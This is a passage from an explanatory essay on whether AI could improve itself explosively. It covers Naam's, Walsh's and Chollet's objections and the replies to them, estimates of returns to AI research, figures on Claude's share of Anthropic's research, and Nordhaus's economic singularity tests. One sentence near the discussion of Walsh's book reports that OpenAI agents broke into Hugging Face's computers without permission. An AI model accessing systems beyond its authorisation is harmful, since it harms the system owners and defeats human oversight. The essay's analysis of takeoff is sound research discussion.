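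Naam's second essay included a graph by a reader, Paul Baumbart, which showed intelligence levelling off in almost every case where difficulty grew faster than intelligence. The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, objects that the graph assumes fixed resources, while a capable AI could obtain more computers or run many copies of itself. Gwern also thinks Naam's examples of hard problems are less discouraging than they look. One example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. In the worst case, the work needed for an exact answer grows exponentially with the number of cities. Yet researchers have solved it exactly for 85,900 cities, and by 2007 had found a tour of 1.9 million cities within 0.05% of the shortest possible.

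Researchers also found a shortcut for protein folding, another of Naam's examples. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory experiments, by learning from known structures instead of calculating the physics exactly. An AI that designs AI could find similar shortcuts. These cases weaken Naam's analogy, but they don't show that he was wrong, because none of them measures how hard it is to improve intelligence.

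### The growth formula

A formula makes it easier to see what the argument depends on. Let I be the intelligence of the best AI, and suppose that AI does the research. Its research output grows as I^a, and the cost of each further unit of intelligence grows as I^d. The speed of progress is the output divided by the cost:

dI/dt = I^a / I^d = I^(a−d)

If a − d is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If it is more than 1, growth is explosive, and the formula reaches infinity on a fixed date. If it is less than 1, growth is slower than exponential.

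Suppose that twice the intelligence gives twice the research output, so a = 1, and that the cost of a further unit grows as the square root of intelligence, so d = 0.5. Then dI/dt = √I, and starting from I = 1 the solution is

I = (1 + t/2)²

The AI keeps improving forever, but each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. The table compares this with two other cases.

| Time | a − d = 0.5 | a − d = 1 | a − d = 1.5 |
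|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |
| 10 | 36 | 22,026 | |

Naam's own example fits the formula with d = 1. If building a mind of intelligence I takes I² units of work in total, each further unit of intelligence takes about 2I. With a = 1, progress is then linear, which is how the AI researcher François Chollet later said that science advances. Naam's claim that intelligence 2 is more than twice as hard as intelligence 1 means that d is above zero. If a = 1, that rules out an explosion. He would be wrong only if a were greater than 1 + d.

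Running more copies of the AI could raise a that far. Suppose each improvement makes the AI better at research and cheaper to run, so the same computers can run more copies. If the number of copies grows in proportion to I, total output grows as I × I, and a rises from 1 to 2. With d still at 0.5, progress moves from the slowest column of the table to the explosive one. The real gain would be smaller, because copies duplicate each other's work and more intelligent models often cost more to run.

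The number of copies has to keep growing for this to work. A constant million copies would speed up research by a fixed factor but would not change the shape of its growth curve. Ord points out that AI research running ten times faster would still fit a decade of progress into each year, without any explosion.

The first human-level AI would run as many copies at once, which is also a reply to Naam's remark about job offers. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate how many AI researchers one company could run. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day, and an AI uses roughly 500,000 tokens on research that takes a person a working day. OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for errors,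 while the leading AI companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI needs no more computing power than today's models.

"Twice as intelligent" has no agreed meaning, which is a difficulty for everyone in this debate. Ord notes that the strength of chess programs has risen roughly in a straight line on the usual Elo scale, but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. The values of a and d also depend on the scale. Researchers therefore often measure something more definite, such as how much computing an AI needs to reach a given level of ability.

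### The returns to AI research

Economists combine the two sides of the problem in one number, r, the percentage by which AI software improves in the long run when research effort rises by 1%. If AI did all the research and the AI workforce grew in step with software efficiency, progress would accelerate if r were above 1 and slow down if it were below 1. Chan and colleagues report that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from historical data in three areas of AI research and found central values between 1.2 and 1.9.

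These estimates average a = 1.40 and d = 0.01 in the growth formula, so a − d is 1.39. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, better software currently doubles the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months, and after full automation each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about a year and a half, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of current progress would take about five weeks.

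This is much slower than Vinge expected. It would still refute Naam's argument, but the estimates are too uncertain to show that it does. The 90% ranges for r are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values at which progress fades. The value of a also looks suspicious, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output, when duplicated work should make the output less than double.

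One likely reason is that AI companies were buying far more computing power in the same years. Some improvements, including the transformer, help a great deal in large training runs but only a little in small ones, so some of the gains that the estimates attribute to researchers may have come from bigger computers. The estimates may also err in the other direction, because they leave out most improvements made after a model's initial training, and because a few brilliant AI researchers could achieve things that any number of mediocre ones could not.

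Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a value of 1 for returns to research, assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. If AI did all the research, progress would then be exactly on the border between fading and accelerating. The evidence on returns is thus compatible with both Naam's view and Good's.

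AI research has also used up some of its easier discoveries. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) mentions removing duplicated text from training data and finding the right balance between model size and the amount of data. Each can be discovered only once, so the next gains have to come from somewhere else.

### Experiments and training time

Even if r is well above 1, an AI workforce could run short of computers for its experiments, and millions of AI researchers would be of little use if most of them were waiting to run theirs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for the final training of its models.

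Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that whether AI software could improve explosively on a fixed stock of computers depends on how easily research labour can replace computing power. It could if more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, for example by choosing them better. If more thinking cannot do this, computing power limits useful research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require discoveries to speed up further discoveries so strongly that a fixed staff of humans could also have started one. Their data did not settle which case holds. According to Chan and colleagues, a crucial unknown is whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs or can stay small.

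Work that only people can do has a similar effect. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, AI's contribution to research grows only as fast as the slower of two processes, the growth in effective computing power and the decline in the share of tasks that need a human. Very efficient AI therefore cannot make up for tasks that still need people. If a tenth of the work stays at human speed, the work as a whole can go at most ten times as fast.

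The time each round of improvement takes is a separate limit. An AI can usually build on an improvement only after someone has put it into a new version, whereas the growth formula treats improvement as continuous. Ord compares this with a microphone too close to a loudspeaker, where the sound has to travel back through the air before it can get louder again. If every round takes at least some minimum time, AI can still improve faster than exponentially, but it can't reach infinity by any fixed date.

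Large training runs now often last three months or more, so a takeoff within hours or days is very unlikely as long as each generation of AI needs a new run. Developers can avoid some of the wait by improving a model they have already trained or giving it better tools, but Ord expects these quick improvements to run out unless the underlying model changes too. He thinks a plausible intelligence explosion would speed up as rounds of improvement got shorter, settle into fast exponential growth and eventually level off. Naam was probably right to doubt a takeoff in the blink of an eye, though one that took many months would still count as a hard takeoff.

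### How much AI research AI does

Naam had nothing to measure in 2014 because no AI could do AI research. In 2026 Anthropic published several figures on how much AI research Claude was doing.

| Measure | Starting point | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Merged lines of code that Claude wrote | A few percent before February 2025 | Over 80% in May |
| Code contributions that Claude wrote | | Over 90% in September |
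| Code merged per day by the typical engineer | 2024 level | 8 times as much, April to June |
| Average daily code per engineer | 2024 level | Over 45 times as much, July to September |
| AI research and development that Claude led | Under 1% in February 2026 | 26% in August |

The May figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and counts lines of code in the company's main codebase. The September figure comes from the company's filing for its stock-market listing. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing does not define a "contribution", which could be a line, a change or a set of changes. The two growth figures also differ because one describes the typical engineer and the other an average. They do not show that engineers became more than five times as productive over the summer.

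Code is also only part of research, and more code is not always better. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that they produced four times as much with the company's best model as without AI, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Thomas Kwa (2026), of the AI evaluator METR, inferred from the eightfold increase that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

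The 26% figure comes closest to measuring who does the research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic applied a scale from Epoch AI to its internal work records, including Slack messages. The scale runs from level 0, with no AI involved, to level 5, where AI works without any human. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic counts as leading, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

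Claude is strongest when someone else has set a clear goal. Anthropic gives each new model the same test of making the code that trains a small AI run as fast as possible. In May 2025 the best Claude model made the code about three times faster, and by April 2026 the figure was about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

Choosing the goal is harder. In another test, Anthropic found 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked Claude what it would have done next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred Claude's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. But at moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Anthropic has also found that people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, so review has become a bottleneck.

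Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether this help already sustains itself. They measure capability with an index from Epoch AI and multiply three quantities. The first is the return to research, which they put at 1. The second is how much research productivity rises with each point on the index. The third, about 6.5, describes how much the index gains from better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if the product exceeds 1, so the second quantity must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. From engineers' reports, they estimate that it has been around 9% since coding agents appeared. That makes the product about 0.6, so AI's improvements to AI are not yet enough to sustain an acceleration without more people or computers.

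That result supports Naam's view for now, but the return has been rising, and Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out that it will soon pass the threshold. They also distinguish AI's ability to improve algorithms from its other abilities, which could lag as the first accelerates. AI would then improve itself rapidly without a matching jump in economic growth, which is where the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of a singularity.

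Naam's claim about difficulty therefore remains undecided. A product above 1 would be strong evidence against him but not proof, because AI might be very good at improving one part of the training process, such as the code that runs on the chips. Progress would then speed up until that part was close to perfect, and slow down again unless AI could improve the other parts as well.

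## Toby Walsh and François Chollet on the limits of intelligence

Like Naam, two AI researchers doubted that a thinking machine would improve itself explosively. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, presented his doubts in a short paper at a workshop in February 2016. François Chollet, a Google engineer who had created Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks, published his in an essay in late 2017.

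Neither Walsh nor Chollet denied that machines could become more intelligent than people. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) expected superhuman AI in "just 30 or 40 years", between 2046 and 2056. He doubted only that such a machine would redesign itself and pull away from human intelligence at an exponential rate. His arguments therefore target Good's intelligence explosion, and he offered only a later guess in response to Kurzweil's date of 2029.

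### The fast-thinking dog

Believers in an intelligence explosion often point out that electronic circuits are much faster than neurons. Walsh replied, adapting an idea of Vinge's, that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. People also need years of experience and training to become intelligent, and he doubted that a higher clock speed could replace that experience and training.

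The dog example shows that speed does not turn one kind of mind into another. But Good's argument starts with a machine that already matches the best human designers, so a better comparison would be an engineer who thinks faster. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites Nick Bostrom's suggestion that an AI might think up to a million times as fast as a person. At that speed, an engineer would do about 2,700 years of thinking in a day. The engineer would be no cleverer but finish far more work, except where it involved waiting for experiments.

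*The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), by Roman Yampolskiy, disputed Walsh's argument that a dog would still be unlikely to play chess if it thought faster. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, had published nearly the same arguments as Walsh a year before him, and now re-examined them for weaknesses. He suggested that a dog might learn to play decent chess if it had thousands of years of training. He compared it with Intel's 286 processor, which was too slow to recognise live speech but could do so if it ran faster. The comparison is weak, because a slow chip can run the same speech program as a fast one, whereas a dog may not have the program it needs to play chess.

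### Whether the human level is a threshold

Bostrom had written that machines would match people only briefly before overtaking them. Walsh saw no reason for anything special to happen when machines reached the human level. Copernicus showed that the Earth is not the centre of the universe, and Darwin showed that people are close relatives of apes. Walsh expected AI to show that human intelligence is nothing special either. He also asked whether the human level that mattered was that of an average person or of the cleverest person who ever lived.

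Yampolskiy's reply relies on the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a person with unlimited time and paper can compute exactly what a Turing machine can. In that sense people belong to a special class, but so does any ordinary computer, including those of the 1950s, and none of those computers began to improve itself.

The relevant threshold is the level of AI researchers, because a machine that designs AI as well as they do can start to speed up its own development. That would be true even if human intelligence were an unremarkable point on the scale from cockroach to genius. Walsh objected that this assumes people are clever enough to build a machine that could set off an intelligence explosion, and they might not be. But as long as people are still improving AI, a machine as good as they are could at least continue at their pace. Whether it would keep accelerating depends on returns,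 the question Naam raised.

There may not be a single level to cross. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticises ranking all minds on one scale of intelligence. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, who write that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". If they are right, AI will match researchers at one part of their job after another, as it already has at writing code but not at choosing problems. This supports Walsh's doubts about a sudden tipping point, but does not rule out a gradual acceleration.

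### Doing a task and getting better at it

Walsh thought one of his strongest arguments was that the ability to do a task differs from the ability to improve at it. He was answering the philosopher David Chalmers, who expected that if machine learning produced a human-level AI, people would soon improve the learning algorithm and produce a better one. Walsh pointed out that learning algorithms had not improved quickly or easily. People had made neural networks much better at recognising speech and objects, but those abilities had done nothing to improve neural networks. People also find it much easier to learn a new skill than to become better at learning.

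The distinction holds for a speech recogniser, since recognising speech has nothing to do with designing networks. Yampolskiy replied that a superintelligence would by definition be better than people at everything, including AI research. He admitted that nobody knew whether intelligence could be improved in this way, and called Walsh's objection probably the strongest of the six. He did not need to assume a system that is better at everything, since an AI that does AI research well can help to improve AI.

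Researchers soon began to build such systems. In November 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google described a neural network that designed other neural networks, some of which rivalled the best human designs on a standard image test. A decade later, AI could do parts of the research itself. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* describes an experiment at Anthropic on whether a weaker AI can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers made modest progress in about a week. AI agents came close to solving the problem in 800 hours, roughly ten times as long as the two people had. But people had chosen the problem, and no AI can yet build its own successor without a lot of human help.

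*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports METR's estimate of how much this help speeds up progress. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress on benchmarks with its earlier rate and found that the company had made two years' worth of progress in one year. It attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have made about 1.2 years' worth without it. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful.

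So AI now improves AI, which Walsh had seen no reason to expect. He had written that people might have to program much of superhuman AI "painfully ourselves", but by 2026 AI was writing most of the code at Anthropic. Part of his distinction still holds, though. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that handing tasks to AI is not the same as automating a whole process, and that neither amounts to recursive self-improvement. Even if AI could do every task that someone can specify, he expects people to remain responsible for the essential but hard-to-specify work in between, which would then limit the pace of progress.

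### Shrinking gains and physical limits

Like Naam, Walsh argued that each improvement might be smaller than the last. If an AI gained 50% from its first redesign and each later gain was half the one before, it would never more than double its original intelligence.

Yampolskiy answered that shrinking gains can still add up to an unlimited total. The standard example is the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., which grows without end. But it is weak support for an intelligence explosion, because it grows extremely slowly. An AI that improved this way would need about 12,000 redesigns to become ten times as intelligent as at the start, and more than 270 million to become twenty times as intelligent. Only measurement can show how fast the gains shrink. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam estimated that AI's effect on its own progress would have to be five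 to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

Any machine must also obey physical limits such as the speed of light. Walsh suggested that intelligence might have its own limits, just as the size of the human brain seems to limit people to roughly 100 to 250 stable relationships. He conceded that people are not necessarily near such a limit, but saw little reason to think it was far above them.

There are some reasons to think that any limit on intelligence lies well above the human level. The brain runs on about 20 watts, has to fit through the birth canal, and sends signals along its nerves at around 100 metres a second. Signals in a wire travel over a million times faster, and a data centre can be as big as its owners can afford. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky argued from the growth of the brain over the last few million years that extra brain had been bringing increasing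 returns. This suggests that humans were not approaching a ceiling, though it is only indirect evidence about machines. Yampolskiy also thought the limits could be too distant to matter, but he weakened his case by adding that the physical constants might change in the meantime.

### Problems that stay hard

Walsh's last argument comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Suppose a courier has n parcels and wants to know whether two vans can carry exactly equal weights. Each parcel can go in either van, so there are 2ⁿ ways to load them. A computer that checks a billion loadings a second can handle up to 46 parcels in a day. The table shows what happens when the computer gets faster.

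| Speed of the computer | Parcels it can handle in a day |
|---|---|
| A billion loadings a second | 46 |
| A thousand times faster | 56 |
| A million times faster | 66 |
| A billion times faster | 76 |

Each thousandfold increase in speed adds only about ten parcels, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If computers doubled in speed every two years, the courier could add one parcel every two years. Exponential growth in computing power produces only linear progress on such a problem, and even less when the work grows faster than 2ⁿ. Other problems cannot be solved by any increase in speed or intelligence. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop.

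But the courier doesn't have to check every loading. Suppose each parcel weighs a whole number of grams, up to 30 kilograms. A computer can keep a list of all the total weights that one van could carry, and update it for each parcel in turn. For 1,000 parcels the total is at most 30 million grams, so the list never has more than about 30 million entries. Updating it 1,000 times takes about 30 billion steps, or half a minute on the slowest computer in the table, while checking every loading would take any of the computers longer than the age of the universe.

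The shortcut fails if the weights are numbers hundreds of digits long, because the list becomes too long to store. Complexity theorists usually classify a problem by its worst cases, so these cases make the problem count as hard even though couriers never encounter them. Walsh knew this, having studied the problem in the 1990s, and his paper acknowledges that AI often uses heuristics, or rules of thumb, to solve problems that are intractable in the worst case.

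He added, correctly, that heuristics have limits too. One example involves a long list of conditions, each of which is met if at least one of three yes-or-no choices comes out right. Tossing a coin for every choice meets seven-eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that no fast method can guarantee even slightly more, even when some set of choices would meet them all. His proof assumes that P is not equal to NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Nearly all computer scientists believe this, though nobody has proved it. But this limit too applies to the worst case, and programs often do much better on the cases that arise in practice.

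A machine also doesn't have to solve a problem perfectly to be more useful than a person. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without working out the perfect game of chess. Yampolskiy similarly argues that a superintelligence would not need to solve undecidable problems, since people can't solve them either.

The argument would matter for an intelligence explosion if designing a better AI were itself a problem of this kind. In one sense it is, since Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that training a neural network with only three neurons is intractable in the worst case. Engineers can still train networks with billions of connections because good enough settings are fairly easy to find. Worst-case hardness alone is no reason to expect progress to stop at any particular level.

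### Chollet's octopus

In "The implausibility of intelligence explosion", first titled "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", Chollet argued that a mind's abilities depend on its body, surroundings and culture, not on the brain alone. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, because it is adapted to having hands, a mouth that sucks and eyes in a moving head. Children who grow up without human company never fully learn to speak. Improving the brain alone would therefore achieve little, just as speeding up only a factory's conveyor belt does not increase its output.

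He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. He concluded that all intelligence is suited to particular problems and that general intelligence does not exist.

Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He objected that the theorem counts every possible world equally, including those with no patterns, while the real world is full of patterns. In his example of predicting coin tosses, a rule that always gives heads a 73% chance works for only one bias. Laplace's rule of succession, which learns from the tosses so far, soon works for any bias. A person can also spot that a coin keeps landing heads, tails, tails, which Laplace's rule would miss. Each predictor is more general than the last in any world that has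 patterns, and the theorem doesn't show that people are the most general predictors possible.

Yudkowsky agreed that a mind needs some experience to use a new body, such as an octopus's, but asked what would follow if an AI needed only three days. He pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which had just taught itself Go from scratch and surpassed every human player in that time. People had needed centuries of games, books and teachers to reach their level.

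This is a good reply for Go, where a computer can play millions of games against itself, but an AI cannot run a drug trial or a company millions of times to see what works. Language models instead acquired their culture from the huge amount of text people had already written. Chollet was right that intelligence needs a culture, but developers could supply one very quickly. They have had less success getting models to learn from new experience. The Week reports that Bostrom compares today's AI to a brilliant, well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

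### IQ and achievement

Chollet next argued that if intelligence were a superpower, people with very high IQs would achieve extraordinary things, and most don't. The Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agreed that the people who changed history rarely did so by intelligence alone. He mentioned William James Sidis, a prodigy who entered Harvard at eleven and spent much of his adult life in minor clerical jobs.

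Intelligence still makes a difference at the top of the range. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed gifted Americans since 1971, found that even within the top 1%, the highest scorers later earned more doctorates and patents than the others in that group. But the gap is far too small to suggest that a slightly more intelligent person could take over the world.

Yudkowsky thought human geniuses were the wrong place to look for the limits of intelligence. The brains of Albert Einstein and John von Neumann were not a hundred times larger than other people's, or ten thousand times faster. Differences among people are tiny compared with the difference between people and chimpanzees, and nobody could have predicted the moon landings by studying the cleverest chimpanzees. This answers Chollet's claim that people show the limits of what intelligence can do, but it does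 not show that a machine could surpass people by as much as people have surpassed chimpanzees.

Chollet attributed human power to civilisation. No one person could build an AI alone, so he saw no reason why one AI should be able to build a better one. Yudkowsky answered that one strong mind can beat a crowd because people share their thoughts so slowly. His example was a 1999 chess game in which Kasparov beat thousands of opponents who discussed their moves online. The example favours Yudkowsky's argument, since science is much easier than chess to divide among many people.

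A company can run many copies of an AI at once, which doesn't fit Walsh's or Chollet's picture of a lone AI. Barak had already recognised that a large, fast population of average minds would speed up discovery. Such a population could build up its own tools and methods, much as Chollet thought a civilisation does. But it would still lack its own laboratories, factories and customers, and would have to use the rest of the world's at the world's speed.

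### Linear progress in science

Chollet considered science an existing example of a self-improving system, because it uses its discoveries to make more discoveries. He argued that it advances linearly even though the resources devoted to it grow exponentially. In his view, physicists achieved about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, and mathematics was not advancing much faster than in 1920. As knowledge grows, researchers must study longer, specialise more narrowly and spend more time coordinating with each other. He concluded that such bottlenecks stop any self-improving system from growing exponentially for long.

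Barak disagreed about the facts, and wrote that science has been accelerating because scientists keep using new tools to make better ones. Yudkowsky accepted Chollet's description of recent decades but blamed bureaucracy, which he did not expect to slow a single AI. He also pointed out that every person has to start learning from nothing, while a computer's knowledge can be copied. He thought the general claim that self-improving systems don't grow exponentially was absurd, since the world economy has done so for a long time. One of Chollet's own examples of a self-improving system, personal investment, also grows exponentially when the returns are steady.

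Chollet's claim about physics is hard to test because there is no agreed unit of discovery. But even if he is right, linear progress could become very fast. If each step takes a fixed multiple of the effort needed for the last, as in Allen and Greaves's complexity brake, the pace depends on how quickly research effort grows. If AI made that effort double every year instead of every fifteen years, progress would be fifteen times as fast but still linear. Chollet's pattern therefore rules out an explosion only if research effort keeps growing at a steady rate, and a self-improving AI might make that rate rise.

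Chollet would answer that a lack of effort did not hold science back. He wrote that human brains were "never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster. He guessed that this would speed up progress about fifty times, whereas computers a thousand times faster would speed it up at most five times. These guesses would look too high to anyone who thinks that experiments determine how fast research moves.

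People who now expect slower progress often name a bottleneck. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* argues that data may be one, because an AI can make its own reliable training data mainly in fields where a computer can check the answers. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that AI is improving itself but doesn't think this leads to a fast takeoff. Both positions are close to Chollet's, but neither includes his claim that all such progress must be linear.

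### Walsh and Chollet in 2025 and 2026

In September 2026, Walsh wrote in the Australian Human Rights Institute's *How would AI actually kill all humans?* that superintelligence was "still perhaps some distance away". He no longer said how many years away. He argued that current models were very good at particular problems but not more intelligent than people in every domain. He admitted that readers might feel less reassured because AI had recently solved one of the seven most famous problems in mathematics.

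Walsh is much more enthusiastic about AI as a research tool. In *KI-Experte Toby Walsh*, an August 2026 interview in Walsroder Zeitung, he said that AI helps him with proofs, and that scientists who don't use it will be unable to compete, like astronomers who ignore the largest telescope. This fits his earlier position, since AI can speed up science without causing an intelligence explosion.

Walsh now writes more about what a very capable machine might do. An excerpt from his book *God AI*, which Live Science published as *AI's 'King Midas' problem* in December 2026, considers an advanced AI that causes a disaster by following a badly thought-out instruction. But he maintains that intelligence is not the same as power. A machine trying to cover the planet with paperclip factories would need planning permission and face lawsuits and protesters. This is a reasonable point about factories,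 but software meets less resistance. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone's permission.

Chollet now accepts that AI systems have some ability to adapt to unfamiliar problems. In 2017 he described them as "hyper specialized in extremely narrow tasks". Two years later he published ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. OpenAI's o3 model did well on the first version in December 2024. In remarks from 2025 collected by Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, Chollet called that version the simplest possible test of the ability to adapt, which a system with almost none of that ability would fail and a system with some would pass. This is a concession about human-level AI, but it doesn't affect his argument against an intelligence explosion.

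In his essay, Chollet had imagined superhuman AIs "developed collectively over centuries". By 2024 he was complaining that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years because the whole industry had followed it into large language models. The complaint suggests that he no longer thought AGI was centuries away, since a delay of five to ten years would matter little on that timescale. Afifi-Sabet (2026) repeated his remark about OpenAI in October 2026 in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*.

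## William Nordhaus's search for a singularity in economic data

Economic growth is easier to measure than the scientific progress Chollet described. The Yale economist William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, used growth data to look for a singularity. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) defined a singularity as the time when an economy's growth rate passes 20% a year. An economy growing at 2.5% a year, a fairly normal rate for the United States, doubles in 28 years, compared with less than four years at 20%.

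This tests Kurzweil's third claim, that human life will be transformed by 2045. An economy could fall short of 20% annual growth even if human-level AI arrived on Kurzweil's schedule. Nordhaus said he was arguing neither for nor against a singularity, and he hoped others would use his tests to track the evidence over time. The *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* published the paper in 2021.

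Nordhaus first pointed out that cheaper computing does not necessarily affect growth. The cost of a standard calculation had fallen by about 53% a year since 1940, but people need food as well as information, and most production still needs labour, energy and materials. The effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily buyers switch from one thing to another. If information becomes 1% cheaper relative to everything else, buyers use σ% more of it relative to everything else. As its price falls, the share of spending that goes to information grows if σ is above 1 and shrinks if σ is below 1, in which case further progress in computing matters less and less.

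### Spending on information goods

A singularity could come about if people shifted their spending towards the goods that improve fastest. Nordhaus called this possibility "Baumol's cost euphoria", the opposite of what economists call Baumol's cost disease. In the 1960s the economist William Baumol noticed that a string quartet needs as many players as it did in Beethoven's day, while factories need ever fewer workers for the same output. Concerts therefore become expensive relative to factory goods. If people keep buying both, slow-improving activities take up a growing share of their spending and drag down overall growth.

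Suppose that productivity grows at a rate h₁ in information and h₂ in handicrafts. The ratio of spending on information to spending on handicrafts then grows at the rate

(σ − 1) × (h₁ − h₂)

Nordhaus's example uses σ = 1.25, h₁ = 10% and h₂ = 0, so the ratio grows by 2.5% a year. Computers made up about 2% of the total in 2000, and at this pace they would reach 2.6% after a decade, almost exactly what happened. But they would take about 155 years to reach half, so even when substitution favours information, the transformation of an economy can take a very long time.

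Nordhaus then compared price changes with spending changes across up to 90 categories of US consumption between 1929 and 2013. On average, goods whose relative prices fell also lost a little of their share of spending, a pattern known as Baumol's disease. The data since 1990 showed a weak opposite pattern, but it was not statistically significant. For a group of well-measured industries, the shift in spending had lowered growth by about 0.1% a year or less.

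### Machines in place of workers

The other route is through production. Nordhaus borrowed a simple model from Herbert Simon, the AI pioneer who had expected machines to do any human work by 1985 but had predicted no great acceleration in productivity. Nordhaus thought these forecasts were inconsistent, because machines that could duplicate people should speed up growth enormously.

The model has two inputs. One is labour, which grows slowly at a rate n. The other is information capital, meaning computers, software and the like, which becomes more productive at a steady rate h. If α is information capital's share of income, output grows at the rate

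α × (h + growth of capital) + (1 − α) × n

If σ is below 1, α shrinks towards zero and output eventually grows only as fast as the labour force. If σ is above 1, α rises towards 1 and production comes to consist of machines making machines. Each unit of capital then produces more every year, which lets the economy invest more in capital, and growth keeps accelerating.

Nordhaus ran the model with a constant workforce, σ = 1.25 and capital that improved by 10% a year. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. Workers' share of income fell towards zero, but by year 80 their wages were rising by 200% a year, because total income was growing faster than their share was shrinking.

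Machines do no research in this model, and information capital improves at a constant 10% a year, so an economic singularity does not require Good's intelligence explosion. If σ were below 1, the economy would grow slowly even if AI improved itself explosively, as Good expected.

### Seven tests

Nordhaus derived one test from the demand side and six from the supply side, and applied them to US data.

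| If a singularity is coming | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending moves to goods that get cheaper | A slight move the other way | Negative |
| Productivity growth speeds up | 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, slightly slower after 1990 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive, but about 2100 |
| Capital gets cheaper ever faster relative to wages | Down 1.5% a year in the 1990s, then 0.5% | Negative |
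| Capital grows much faster than output | Slower than output since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | From 4.6% in 1960 to 10.1% in 2012 | Positive, but over 100 years away |
| Wages rise ever faster | 2.0% a year in the 1990s, then 1.1% | Negative |

The dates come from the simulation, in which growth passes 20% when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. If the share kept rising as it had since 2000, it would reach that level in 2100, plus or minus 20 years. The table's figures for information capital combine information-processing equipment with software, research and other intellectual property. Computers alone fell from 0.7% of the total in 1990 to 0.5% in 2012.

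The two positive results are weaker than they look. In the model, capital means information technology, but the official income figures also include earnings from buildings, oil wells and family businesses, so capital's share can rise for reasons unrelated to computers. Nordhaus also reached his dates by extending trends for 85 years or more, which is why he called his conclusion tentative. Salon's writer mocked Kurzweil for using the same method.

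Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, had argued that official statistics miss most of the benefits of digital technology, partly because so much of it is free. Nordhaus tried to estimate the missing value. He assumed that 245 million adults each spent half an hour a day online for personal reasons, and that this time was worth $9 an hour more to them than whatever they would otherwise have done. He put the total at about $135 billion, or 0.7% of GDP, but his assumptions give about $400 billion. The error makes little difference, since even $400 billion, spread over twenty years, adds only about 0.1 percentage points a year to growth.

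### Robert Gordon and the slowdown

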